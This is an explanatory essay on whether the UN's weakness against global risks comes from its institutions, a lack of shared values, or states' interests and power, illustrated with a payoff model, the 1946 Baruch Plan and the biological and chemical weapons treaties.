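# United Nations reform and global risks: is the obstacle the institution or a lack of shared values?

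## What the United Nations can do, and three explanations of its weakness

The United Nations (UN) is an organisation of 193 states. Its founders signed the Charter, the treaty that created it, in San Francisco in June 1945, hoping to spare later generations another world war. Governments and campaigners have since asked it to deal with a longer list of dangers: nuclear and biological weapons, pandemics, wars between great powers and, most recently, advanced artificial intelligence (AI). These are global risks, meaning dangers that could do serious harm across most of the world and that no state can remove alone.

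Many people think the UN is too weak to deal with global risks, but they disagree about why. Some blame its rules, powers and funding, some blame a lack of shared values among its members, and others blame the conflicting interests of powerful states. Which explanation is right affects which reforms are likely to help. If the trouble lies in what governments want, a campaign to rewrite the Charter would be largely wasted. So would an appeal to common values if one state's vote can block what the rest already agree on.

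### Who may decide what

Every member state has one vote in the General Assembly. The Assembly may discuss almost anything under the United Nations Charter, but outside the UN's internal affairs it can only make recommendations. A government that votes for an Assembly resolution on disarmament has no legal duty to disarm. Within the organisation, the Assembly has the authority to approve the budget, divide the cost among the members and elect the ten non-permanent members of the Security Council. Budget questions and recommendations on peace and security need a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting. Article 12 bars the Assembly from making recommendations about a dispute while the Security Council is dealing with it, unless the Council asks for them.

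The Security Council can give orders that every UN member has agreed, under Article 25 of the Charter, to carry out. Its fifteen members are the permanent five (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and ten others that serve two-year terms. The Council usually gives binding orders under Chapter VII, after determining that a situation is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It may then tell all members to cut trade, transport, communications or diplomatic relations with the offender, and if that is not enough, it may turn to force. The Charter doesn't define a "threat to the peace", so its text allows the Council to apply the phrase to a disease or a technology. *In Defense of Multilateralism* (Barrett, Guéhenno and colleagues, 2026), a report by seven scholars with long experience of the UN, describes the Council's response to the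 West African Ebola epidemic of 2014. The steps it describes were mild, with the Council calling on states to lift general travel and border restrictions.

The Council has no troops of its own. Under Article 43, members were to promise it forces through special agreements, which each country would have to ratify, but military action still depends on what individual governments are willing to supply.

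Any Security Council decision that is not procedural needs nine votes out of fifteen and the concurrence of the five permanent members, so any one of them can veto it by voting against it. By long practice, an abstention does not count as a veto. A state that is party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on a peaceful settlement under Chapter VI, but Article 27 contains no such rule for sanctions or force under Chapter VII, so a permanent member can veto enforcement against itself. The veto also covers the Council's recommendations on who becomes Secretary-General and on admitting, suspending or expelling a member state.

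The Secretary-General heads the Secretariat, the UN's permanent staff, who may not take instructions from any government. The Secretary-General may bring threats to peace before the Security Council, but nobody in the Secretariat can order a state to do anything. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which does research for the US Congress, notes that the Secretary-General, as chief administrator, may also reorganise some departments and offices.

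The specialised agencies, among them the World Health Organization, the International Labour Organization (ILO) and, technically, the World Bank, are outside this core. Each has its own treaty, members, governing body and funds. Barrett and colleagues point out that if states abolished the UN, nothing would directly happen to the ILO or the World Bank. An Assembly resolution on reform does not bind the agencies, and their voting rules also differ. At the World Bank, a state's voting power depends largely on the size of its contribution. At the ILO, employers and workers hold half of the 56 seats on the governing body. "Reforming the UN" can therefore mean several separate negotiations with different participants.

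Changing the powers of the main organs requires amending the Charter. Under Article 108, two thirds of all the Assembly's members, at present 129 states, must first vote for the amendment. Two thirds of the members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, must then ratify it through their own constitutional processes. A ratified amendment binds every member, including those that opposed it. Each permanent member can therefore block any attempt to remove its veto, even if its legislature simply never takes up the amendment. The members have amended the Charter only to enlarge the Security Council and the Economic and Social Council and to adjust the voting numbers to match, in changes that took force in 1965, 1968 and 1973. Amendments proposed by a general review conference under Article 109 need the same ratification.

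### How members pay for it

Governments fund the UN partly through assessed contributions, which are compulsory dues. The Assembly sets them using a formula based on national income, population and debt, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The regular budget, which covers the UN's day-to-day running, is $3.45 billion for 2026. The United States owes 22% of it, China 20% and Japan 6.9%, according to *US Arrears to the UN Reach $4.26 Billion Amid Funding Cuts* (2026), a Legis1 news report on Congressional Research Service figures. Peacekeeping has a separate budget and a separate scale of dues. Schaefer (2026), in testimony to the US House of Representatives, put the American bill for both budgets at about $2.2 billion for the year, more than those of 184 other countries combined. The United States has long objected that the smallest payers, which owe less than $40,000 each, have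 the same vote on how to spend the money.

Voluntary contributions make up most of the rest. Human Rights Watch's *The UN Funding Crisis and Human Rights Work* (2026) puts them at nearly three quarters of all UN funding. Donors increasingly tie them to particular projects. Of the $67.6 billion that the whole UN system received in 2023, Barrett and colleagues count one fifth as assessed dues, 8% as untied gifts and 61% as money donors had earmarked for an issue, country or region. How much of the work agreed by the members gets done therefore depends on the choices of individual donors. The sums are also modest for the work. The 2024–25 peacekeeping budget of $5.6 billion was smaller than the New York City Police Department's budget.

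UN dues are compulsory, but members do not always pay them. On 30 September 2026 the United States owed $4.26 billion, of which $2.95 billion was for peacekeeping. According to Legis1, part of the peacekeeping debt accumulates because Congress capped the American share at 25% in 1994, while the Assembly charges 26.15%. Some of the debt is more deliberate, since the Trump administration has delayed or halted payments to several UN bodies. It has not stopped paying altogether. *US plans $725 million payment towards large UN debt*, in The Jerusalem Post, reported on a congressional document showing that the administration intended to pay off some of what it owed.

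The Charter's one penalty for unpaid dues is in Article 19, under which a member loses its General Assembly vote once its arrears reach the dues of the two preceding years. Venezuela had lost its vote by January 2026, owing $38 million. Two years of American dues at the 2026 rate come to roughly $4.4 billion, so the United States, the largest debtor, was not far from the threshold in September, though the exact figure depends on past assessments. Even if it crossed the threshold, the United States would lose only its Assembly vote and would keep its seat and veto in the Security Council.

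### Four complaints in one

The charge that the UN is too weak for global risks runs together four complaints, and the evidence for each is different.

One explanation is that the United Nations struggles to make decisions. The General Assembly can pass resolutions but can't make them binding. The Security Council can bind all member states, but only if none of its five permanent members, who are rivals, uses its veto. Some of the indecision is habit, however. Barrett and colleagues urge states to vote more often on major goals and spend less time building consensus, which they could do now under the existing Charter.

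Another complaint is that the UN cannot verify whether states are keeping their agreements. The Security Council may investigate any dispute that could endanger peace, but the Charter creates no permanent corps of inspectors and gives UN officials no right to enter a laboratory or data centre. Verification exists where states have accepted it in a separate agreement, such as the safeguards agreements under which the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear material. The complaint therefore applies much less to the wider UN system than to the Charter.

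The usual complaint about the UN is that it cannot compel states to act. The Security Council can compel small and medium-sized states when its five permanent members agree, but it has no legal means of compelling those five. If a state wins a case at the International Court of Justice, the UN's court, and the loser ignores the judgment, the winner can turn to the Council, but a permanent member can veto action there too. Ryan (2026), in *From Reform to Reinvention*, a paper for the Toda Peace Institute, notes that Russia in Ukraine, and the United States alongside Israel in Iran, have conducted offensive operations without Council authorisation.

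Finally, the UN is short of money, which would hamper it even if its rules were perfect. The problem is old, but it has recently become an emergency. On 1 July 2026 the UN's controller, Chandramouli Ramanathan, warned that the regular budget had no cash beyond August unless more dues came in, as Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026) reported.

Defenders reply that "UN" can mean two things, which Barrett and colleagues call the "first UN", the forum in which governments meet and vote, and the "second UN", the officials, funds and programmes that carry out the work. When a draft resolution fails in the Security Council, an ambassador has blocked it on instructions from their government, and better management in the Secretariat would not have changed the result. A badly run field mission is a different kind of failure, and different people are responsible for it. Barrett and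 colleagues add that the founders built the UN without the power to hold states accountable or enforce rules. This slightly overstates the case, since the same report describes the Council as able to enforce norms when it is united. It would be more exact to say that the founders gave the UN the power to compel states but exempted the five most able to do harm.

Ryan does not accept this as a defence. He grants that the Council's paralysis is a failure of its most powerful members, but says that if a few states can immobilise the main security organ, the organ has a design problem. The claim that the members chose these limits is also somewhat too simple, because membership has almost quadrupled since 1945 and most of today's members joined on terms that others had written. But reformers still have to explain why the governments that wanted a limited UN, and that must ratify any change, would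 now want a stronger one.

### Technical, structural and value-based reform

A technical reform changes the UN's procedures, staffing, budgets or mandates but not its powers or voting rules. The members made a significant one in June 2026. Under a 75-year-old rule, the UN had to credit unspent money back to its members at the end of each budget period, even when the money was unspent because they had never paid it. Unpaid dues forced the UN to underspend, and the resulting credits reduced the next round of dues. The United Nations' *Fifth Committee Approves Landmark Decision to Ease UN's Chronic Liquidity Crisis*, a record of the Assembly's budget committee meeting, describes a four-year trial in which the UN will return unspent funds only where it holds the cash. The controller had faced returning $1.5 billion within a year but now expected to return about $320 million.

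A structural reform changes who decides in the UN or what it can compel, and usually needs a Charter amendment. The clearest example is the enlargement of the Security Council from eleven members to fifteen, which took effect in 1965. It raised the threshold for a decision from seven votes to nine and left the veto unchanged. Since then, nine of the ten elected members have been able to pass a procedural motion without a permanent member's vote, whereas the previous six elected members always needed at least one.

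Value-based reform tries to change what states and officials accept as binding, through common principles, ethics or norms. For example, the General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948 as a resolution it had no power to enforce, and the declaration became a standard for judging governments.

Writers and diplomats use these words loosely, especially "technical", which sometimes means minor and sometimes means that a subject should be free of politics. At the same June meeting, Israel's delegate called the budget committee a "technical and non-political body" while objecting to a peacekeeping text that pressed Israel to pay for its shelling of a UN compound in 1996. Ryan uses "reform" for gains in efficiency and "reinvention" for changes to the veto, representation and financing, which he insists are political acts rather than technical adjustments. "Structural"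 is also used loosely. The Congressional Research Service says that UN80, the cost-cutting and reorganisation programme the Secretary-General began in 2025, includes "structural changes", meaning steps to reduce redundancy. Those steps are technical in the sense defined above, even if many people lose their jobs. A reform can be large, painful and bitterly political and still be technical if it leaves the same states with the same powers.

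### Institutions, values, or interests and power

People who say that states lack shared values often mean that states have different interests, disagree about the facts or distrust each other. Suppose two governments fail to agree on a ban on one kind of dangerous virus research. Their values may differ, if one cares little about deaths abroad. They may care equally but have different interests, because one leads the field and would lose more by stopping. They may disagree about the facts, if one government's scientists think a virus is likely to escape from the laboratory and the other's think this very unlikely. Or they may agree on all of this but not trust each other, because each expects the other to sign the ban and continue the research in secret.

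Each explanation calls for a different remedy. A scientific panel can narrow a disagreement about facts, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change tries to do for the climate. Inspection helps states trust each other. Barrett and colleagues observe that nuclear safeguards were meant to assure every state that others were keeping their obligations. Neither remedy does much about a government that understands the danger and expects to gain more than it loses. In that case, either someone has to change what the government stands to gain or lose, or the government has to come to care about the losses of others.

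The institutional explanation, one of three for the UN's weakness, is that the same states with the same aims would do better under different rules, powers or funding. The 2026 change to the credit rule is modest evidence for this. Nobody's values or interests had shifted and some members were still not paying, but the UN expected to keep more than $1.2 billion that it would otherwise have had to credit back. Institutionalists still have to explain where the rules come from. If the permanent five have to ratify any limit on the veto, a bad rule may reflect their interests.

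On the values explanation, rules work only among members who accept them as binding even when following them is against their interests. Ryan, who is mostly an institutionalist, similarly argues that democratic backsliding weakens an organisation that presumes the rule of law, as more of its members stop honouring it at home. But every member has already accepted the principles of the Charter, including the ban on the use of force, and some break them. The explanation must therefore be about the values that motivate governments rather than the ones they profess, and motivating values are hard to observe separately from the conduct they are supposed to explain.

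According to the explanation from interests and power, the UN does what its strongest members want, or at least no more than they will tolerate. Barrett and colleagues take the view that institutional rules bind states but decisions ultimately reflect the geopolitics of the time. They report that peacekeeping has contained conflicts, especially in the period when the permanent members had no major disagreements. The Charter was the same in good years and bad, so its text cannot account for that difference. The weakness of this explanation is that almost any action can be described afterward as in a state's interest, so it only explains something when there is independent evidence of what the state stood to gain.

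### Finding the binding constraint

All three explanations will usually be somewhat true of any given failure, so it is more useful to ask which obstacle is the binding constraint. This is the obstacle whose removal alone would change the outcome, while removing the others first would change little. To find it, one can imagine removing each obstacle on its own and ask what would happen.

The main cause of the UN's cash shortage is non-payment, and most of the problem would go if all members paid in full and on time. At the end of 2025 the United States alone accounted for more than 95% of unpaid regular-budget dues, by Ryan's figures. Under UN80 the organisation has cut the 2026 budget and about 2,900 posts, yet the shortage has continued, which suggests that overspending was not the main cause, although UN80 does not set out to solve specific financial problems, according to the Congressional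 Research Service's *The United States and United Nations Reform*. Presenting a budget of $3.3 billion for 2027, Secretary-General António Guterres told members that "efficiency alone cannot compensate for an unstable financial foundation", according to Global Issues' *'Need for UN has never been greater,' UN chief says* (2026). The change to the credit rule helped, but only by buying time, and Ramanathan compared it to plugging holes so that a leaking boat could reach the shore. None of this shows that non-payment is the main obstacle to anything besides solvency, since the veto would remain even if every member paid.

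The Center on International Cooperation's *Financing the United Nations* (2026) sorts financial reforms by who has the authority to make them. The Secretary-General can base the budget on realistic assumptions about payment and protect core functions. Member states control payment discipline, the loss of votes under Article 19 and the balance between assessed and voluntary money, which limits what even a capable Secretary-General can achieve.

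Most global risks have no such record to inspect. A hypothetical example with invented numbers shows how the three explanations can interact. Two states, A and B, each choose whether to show restraint with a dangerous technology or to race ahead. The table gives A's payoff first.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Left to themselves, A and B both race, because each gains 1 by racing whatever the other does. They end with 1 each when they could have had 3 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

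Now add an institution and some fellow feeling. Inspectors catch a racing state with probability p and fine it f, so racing carries an expected cost of pf. Each state also gives the other's payoff a weight w, where w = 0 is indifference and w = 1 means caring about the other's payoff as much as one's own. Suppose B restrains. If A restrains too, A counts its own 3 plus w times B's 3. If A races, it counts 4, less the expected fine, plus w times B's payoff of 0. Restraint is at least as good when

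3 + 3w ≥ 4 − pf, which is the same as pf + 3w ≥ 1.

Inspection alone can meet this condition. With no concern for each other (w = 0), an even chance of detection (p = 0.5) and a fine of 2 give pf = 1, which is just enough. Concern alone can also meet it, since w = 1/3 gives 3w = 1 with no inspectors. Half the inspection combined with half the concern works equally well. In this version, an institutionalist and a believer in common values would each be right that their own remedy works, but wrong to call the other's a waste of time. Strictly, neither obstacle is a binding constraint, because removing either one is enough.

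If the technology promised a decisive military lead, the prize for racing alone might rise from 4 to 6. The condition for mutual restraint would then be 3 + 3w ≥ 6 − pf, or pf + 3w ≥ 3. The earlier inspection regime and the earlier level of concern each contribute 1, so mutual restraint fails even with both. With inspection alone, at the same even chance of detection, the fine would have to triple to 6. Concern alone would require w = 1, meaning that each government values foreigners' gains and losses as highly as its own citizens', which no government does. Only the prize changed between the two versions, so interests and power explain the failure better in this case. Lowering the prize back to 4 would restore restraint if either of the earlier remedies were in place.

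Trust hardly matters with the first set of numbers, because once pf + 3w exceeds 1, a state does better by restraint whatever the other does. If the prize for racing alone is lowered to 2, with no fine and no concern, the outcome depends on trust. Each state then prefers restraint if it expects restraint (3 against 2) and racing if it expects racing (1 against 0).

The model leaves out a great deal. It has two equal states that each choose once, but in reality many unequal states deal with each other repeatedly, and companies may be the ones racing. It also assumes that inspectors never accuse an innocent state and that states know the payoffs, though real governments disagree about whether a technology is dangerous at all.

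The model's largest omission is that somebody has to set up the fine, and the states that would pay it must first consent. In the symmetrical version, both should be glad to, since a credible fine raises each state's payoff from 1 to 3. But a state that expects to win the race does not sign, because it would get 3 under the treaty and hopes for 6 outside it. If a permanent member of the Security Council does sign, it can still veto Council penalties against itself. The sizes of p and f therefore depend on what powerful states will accept, even though both look like facts about an institution. What those states will accept depends on how large they think the prize is and perhaps on how much they care about everyone else.

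## The Baruch Plan of 1946: a UN authority for atomic energy

In 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, governments negotiated at the UN for the first time over inspections and penalties for a dangerous technology. The American, British and Soviet foreign ministers had proposed a UN Atomic Energy Commission in Moscow the previous December, and the General Assembly created it on 24 January. Its twelve members were the eleven countries then on the Security Council, plus Canada. Its task was to suggest how states could share basic science, limit atomic energy to peaceful uses, eliminate atomic weapons and protect states that kept the rules from those that cheated. It could only make recommendations to the Security Council.

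### The Acheson–Lilienthal report

To prepare the American position, a State Department committee under Dean Acheson, the under-secretary of state, appointed five consultants. David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned power company, chaired the group. Its best-known member was J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, and the other three were company executives. Most people who had thought about the problem wanted to ban atomic weapons and have inspectors enforce the ban. The consultants began with the same idea but unanimously gave it up in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

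Their objection was that making fuel for a power station and making the explosive for a bomb involve mostly the same steps, so an inspector at a uranium mine or a reactor would have to judge what the owners intended to do with the product. A single plant for separating bomb-grade uranium would need an estimated 300 inspectors, who would have to question staff of every rank and keep track of scientists, probably even students. Few good scientists would want such a job. Inspectors who did no research of their own would also fall behind the people they were watching, and might not recognise a new kind of factory. And each government, fearing that others were cheating, would have a reason to cheat first.

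The consultants proposed moving the dangerous work from individual countries to an Atomic Development Authority, which states would set up under the UN by treaty. The Authority would control the world's uranium and thorium, run the plants that turned them into bomb material and have the sole right to study atomic explosives. Governments and companies could still use radioactive tracers in medicine, run small research reactors and operate some power stations with fuel leased from the Authority. If a state opened its own uranium mine, that alone would be a violation, and nobody would have to prove what the ore was for. The consultants called this a "red light". The idea particularly suited atomic energy because uranium was the only natural material that could sustain a chain reaction, and rich deposits existed in relatively few places.

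The plan could give warning of a violation but could not prevent one. A government might seize an Authority plant on its own soil, so the consultants wanted to spread plants and stockpiles among countries so that others could respond with the plants on theirs. The plan also relied on "denatured" fuel, with additives that would supposedly make it useless for bombs without a large industrial effort. Scientists at the time believed this would work, but Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) note in their history of these proposals, *International Control of Powerful Technology*, that it is not technically possible.

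The order of steps was the most sensitive part of the plan. The last section of *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, reprinted by Atomic Archive, makes control of raw materials the Authority's first job. Foreign geologists would therefore have to enter the Soviet Union early, while American plants and bombs would pass to the Authority later. The consultants left the rest of the timetable to negotiation, arguing that it would affect whether states accepted the plan but not whether the plan worked. They also assured American readers that if the plan collapsed midway, the United States would still have bomb plants on its territory and be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons". Acheson's committee added in a covering letter that the United States need not stop making bombs when the Authority opened. The State Department published both the report and the letter, so Soviet officials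 could read these assurances.

### Baruch's changes and Gromyko's reply

President Harry Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan. As Zaidi and Dafoe recount, Baruch refused to be a mere "messenger boy" for the report and revised it to leave more of the mining and refining to private companies. He presented the result to the Commission on 14 June 1946, in a speech that Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) gives in full. He kept the Authority and its control of dangerous plants. His main addition was "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for offences such as possessing a bomb, separating material for one or seizing an Authority plant.

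Baruch also wanted no veto in atomic matters, so that no permanent member could shield itself from punishment. He argued there would be no time for long debate, because a country that seized a plant might build a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the control system was working and the penalties were in place.

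Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, proposed almost the reverse order five days later. Under his draft treaty, reproduced in an official Soviet collection on the Marxists Internet Archive, states would promise never to use or make atomic weapons and would destroy their stocks within three months of the treaty taking effect. Within six months, each would pass laws to punish violators. The treaty needed ratification by all five permanent members of the Security Council and had no provision for inspectors. Gromyko separately proposed a committee to oversee compliance under the Council, where the veto would still apply. According to *Atomic Energy Control*, a New Zealand press report on Papers Past, he told a committee of the Commission in July that the Council could impose sanctions, that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, and that only cooperation among nations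 could guarantee control.

Gromyko was asking the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, to destroy them in return for other states' promises. Baruch was asking the Soviet Union to open its territory and give up its own bomb programme while the United States kept its bombs and perhaps went on making more. Either country could lose badly if it went first and the other backed out.

### The vote and the Soviet bomb

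The Soviet position moved a little in the autumn. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway traces the change through cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. On 12 October Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist advising the Soviet delegation, warned Molotov that the Soviet position was weak because the delegation seemed to oppose verification altogether. Molotov then proposed permanent international control, with special inspection bodies within the Security Council system, and Stalin approved this on 9 November. In December the General Assembly passed a disarmament resolution (text at the National Library of New Zealand) that called for both a ban on atomic weapons and safeguards "by way of inspection and other means", but left open which should come first.

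Baruch insisted that the Commission vote on a report containing the principles of his plan. On 30 December ten members voted in favour, none against, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and Holloway gives this as the reason the plan failed. A Soviet veto was certainly enough to stop the plan in the Council, but the plan also required a treaty, which the Soviet Union could have refused to sign even if the Charter had contained no veto.

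Talks continued for more than a year. In June 1947 Gromyko offered an International Control Commission whose own inspectors would visit mines and plants periodically and investigate suspected violations. But states would keep their own plants, and the ban on atomic weapons would have to be in force before they concluded the inspection treaty. In his memoir *A forerunner of the NPT?* (1986; the NPT is the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty), Goldschmidt recalls that the majority never considered the offer a possible basis for discussion. He was then a scientific adviser to the French delegation and helped draft the rejection, which passed by nine votes to two in April 1948. In May the Commission reported deadlock after more than 200 meetings.

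Meanwhile both countries kept developing nuclear weapons. The first Soviet reactor started up on Christmas Eve 1946, six days before the vote. The American stockpile grew from about half a dozen bombs in mid-1946 to about two dozen in mid-1948. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, years earlier than many American officials had expected.

### Was the design at fault?

Baruch's attack on the veto is the easiest part of the design to fault. Critics at the time, including Acheson and Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace, pointed out that the veto would hardly matter if a great power broke the treaty. The other signatories could respond as they chose, including by going to war, and the threat of war was the only penalty likely to deter a great power. Abolishing the veto would have added little to enforcement, but it gave the Soviet Union another reason to refuse. Goldschmidt notes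 that the veto had been a major condition of the Soviet Union's joining the UN, and in the Commission it could count only on Poland. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that Baruch left himself little room to compromise after telling the American public that the veto issue was vital.

But dropping the clause would probably not have saved the plan, because Gromyko also rejected international ownership. In March 1947 he told the Security Council that unlimited control by an international authority would mean unlimited interference in a nation's internal affairs, as Papers Past's *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed* reported.

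Inspection was a harder problem. The Soviet Union relied on secrecy to protect its military and industrial sites from American bombs, and a list of its uranium mines and reactors would have identified targets. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring that would have given the United States enough information without looking to Soviet leaders like a threat to their existence. International ownership did not solve this problem, because although it might have reduced the number of inspectors, it would have brought in foreign geologists and plant managers.

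### Distrust, values and interests

Goldschmidt calls the failure a "tragedy of mutual distrust". The two governments had quarrelled over Poland, Germany and Iran, and Soviet spies had obtained secrets from the American bomb project. Skobel'tsyn expected that any international control body would in reality be American. Distrust is not a satisfying explanation, however, because much of it was well founded. Stalin had launched a crash programme in August 1945 to build a bomb, and many American officials wanted to keep theirs. Knowing more about each other's plans might have made both governments even less willing to sign.

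Baruch told the Commission that it faced "a problem more of ethics than of physics". Governments' stated principles showed little sign of ethical disagreement, since a committee of all the UN's members had unanimously approved the December resolution. But that vote did not show what they would risk for those principles. Zaidi and Dafoe list radically greater concern about a nuclear arms race among the few changes that might have made agreement possible. Stalin appeared to fear neither the bomb's destructive effects nor an arms race, and most American policymakers were not looking more than a decade or so ahead.

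American complacency came partly from a factual mistake that people with the best of values could also have made. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, thought the Soviet Union lacked the industry and high-grade uranium to catch up soon, and one American war plan assumed the US monopoly on the bomb would probably last until 1956. Better intelligence might have made a deal seem more urgent, but Zaidi and Dafoe suggest it could also have led to a preventive war.

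Interests explain more, and the evidence for them goes beyond the refusal to agree. The United States was bringing its troops home and relied on the bomb to offset the Soviet army in Europe, according to a US Department of Energy history on OSTI, the department's research website. The Soviet Union badly wanted a bomb of its own. The historian Vladislav Zubok, whom Zaidi and Dafoe cite, estimates that its programme cost more in absolute terms than the American one, although the country was far poorer.

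### Could a different sequence have worked?

Wallace complained in 1946 that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. Baruch wanted to see both before the United States decided whether to proceed. A fairer plan might have had the United States stop making bombs early on, or declare its stockpile in exchange for the survey of Soviet uranium. The late 1940s were an unusually good time to try this because, as Goldschmidt points out, the stockpile was so small that the American government could not have hidden a significant number of bombs.

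Both governments at some point considered a looser order of stages. The State Department's plan of December 1945 allowed one stage to begin before the previous one was complete. But when Secretary of State James Byrnes left key passages on stages out of the proposal he took to Moscow, Truman was upset and Byrnes had to put them back. The collection on the Marxists Internet Archive records a 1948 Soviet proposal to ban atomic weapons and start international control at the same time. The collection's commentary is partisan, and the proposal came only about a year before the first Soviet test.

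Nobody offered Stalin a fairer sequence of steps in 1946, so it is uncertain how he would have responded to one. His crash programme does not prove that he would have refused, because the United States was also building bombs while it negotiated, and a government that hoped for a deal might still want a bomb in case the talks failed. The cables are better evidence. They show that Stalin and Molotov worded their proposals carefully and accepted inspection in principle, but Holloway, in the Wilson Center essay, warns that this does not mean they thought agreement possible or even desirable. He describes no cable in which Stalin considered stopping the bomb programme in return for an American concession. Stalin also opposed foreign missions on Soviet soil, and any workable sequence would eventually have required admitting inspectors.

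Holloway quotes Gromyko, who was sure forty years later that Stalin would never have given up the Soviet bomb and had known that Truman would keep the American ones. This is a late recollection of another man's intentions, but Gromyko had conducted the negotiations himself. He also had little obvious reason to invent the remark, since it is hard to reconcile with the official Soviet account, which blamed the Americans entirely.

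Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more causes than it needed. They think that clearer and better-informed policymaking would probably not have saved the plan, and that only a very different history might have, such as one in which Stalin died in the autumn of 1945 and his successors were more accommodating. If they are right, no single obstacle was decisive, because removing any one would have left others. A fairer sequence, though, could have worked only if both governments preferred a world without atomic bombs to one in which they had their own, and the evidence suggests that Stalin, at least, did not.

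A more modest deal is easier to imagine. Goldschmidt thought serious talks on the Soviet Union's 1947 inspection offer might have led to a treaty that left each of the two powers with a limited number of bombs, though he did not believe either would have renounced the bomb in 1948. When Gromyko made the offer, Goldschmidt wrote to colleagues in Paris that the chance of a general agreement had risen from one in ten thousand to perhaps one in fifty. He later allowed that Soviet leaders may have felt safe offering inspection because they were sure the West would refuse. Western governments eventually adopted much the same approach, in which International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visited plants that states continued to own. By 1986, 127 states without nuclear weapons had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty on those terms, and the two superpowers had tens of thousands of bombs.

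## Treaties on biological weapons, chemical weapons and pandemics

In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted atomic bombs, so a UN authority would have had to enforce an aim that neither fully shared. By contrast, almost every government says it wants a world without biological weapons, chemical weapons and pandemics, and states have written these aims into treaties without amending the UN Charter. The institutions behind the treaties differ widely. A permanent inspectorate checks for chemical weapons, but nobody inspects for biological ones. The World Health Organization (WHO) can ask a government about an outbreak but cannot enter the country uninvited.

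### A ban on biological weapons without inspectors

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, but states could still make and keep them. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, in force since 1975, also bans developing, producing, stockpiling and transferring biological weapons. It forbids any biological agent or toxin of a type or in a quantity that has no peaceful or protective justification, so a laboratory may keep a little anthrax to test a vaccine but not tonnes of it. Because the convention does not list specific agents, it covers organisms nobody had thought of in 1972. Its wording also makes a violation depend largely on purpose, which the Acheson–Lilienthal consultants had thought inspectors could not reliably judge.

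The negotiators of the Biological Weapons Convention did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union opposed inspections on its territory, and Western governments could accept this because they saw little military use for biological weapons compared with nuclear ones. President Richard Nixon had already renounced American biological weapons in 1969. A member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto an investigation. Russia made the first such complaint in 2022, alleging American military research in Ukrainian laboratories, but only China joined it in voting for an inquiry.

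The Soviet Union itself broke the Convention on a huge scale. It employed tens of thousands of people and prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons, using a nominally civilian pharmaceutical organisation called Biopreparat as cover. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and American officials who suspected otherwise could not prove it. Western governments learned the size of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989.

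Inspectors might have found evidence of the Soviet weapons programme sooner. When American and British experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991, they saw equipment that made little sense for civilian research. But the defector Vladimir Pasechnik had already told their governments what to look for, and Russia later kept visitors out of its military laboratories.

From 1995 to 2001 the members negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations of relevant laboratories, visits to check them and investigations of suspected violations. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose defence and business secrets. Both arguments had some force, since a small biological weapons plant can look like a vaccine plant and a cheat can clean it quickly. Supporters of the protocol replied that visits would still make cheating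 riskier and more expensive. The United States also had secret projects of its own to protect. Weeks later, The New York Times reported that American agencies had secretly built a small germ plant and a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet for what they called defensive research. The talks collapsed without American consent, though they might have failed even with it because several other governments disliked parts of the draft.

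Members returned to the subject in December 2022, when they set up a working group on strengthening the Convention. President Donald Trump told the General Assembly in 2025 that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the ban with an AI verification system. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reports that Secretary-General António Guterres, in a message to the group on 7 December 2026, noted that the Convention still had no way to verify compliance and no permanent body to follow the science. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*, the group hoped to agree that week on recommendations for the 2027 review conference, including a mechanism for assessing new science and measures for international assistance. On verification, the group was discussing only "a path" towards strengthening it.

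The group works by consensus, so any member can block even small steps. Companies now make DNA to order, and one that doesn't screen its orders could sell a customer part of a dangerous virus. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* (2026) argues that states could require screening without a new treaty, by clarifying that it is required by the Convention and by Resolution 1540, a binding Security Council order of 2004 to keep such weapons from terrorists and other non-state groups. The paper nonetheless predicts that consensus on any new or wider obligation will be difficult.

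### Chemical weapons inspections

Unlike the biological treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has inspectors. They work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), a separate body in The Hague that the treaty's 193 members fund. Within 30 days of joining, a state must declare any chemical weapons and the plants that made them. It must also declare civilian factories that make or use certain chemicals, which the treaty sorts into three lists by their danger and ordinary uses. Inspectors check the declarations, watch the destruction of weapons and visit a sample of civilian factories, around 240 in a normal year.

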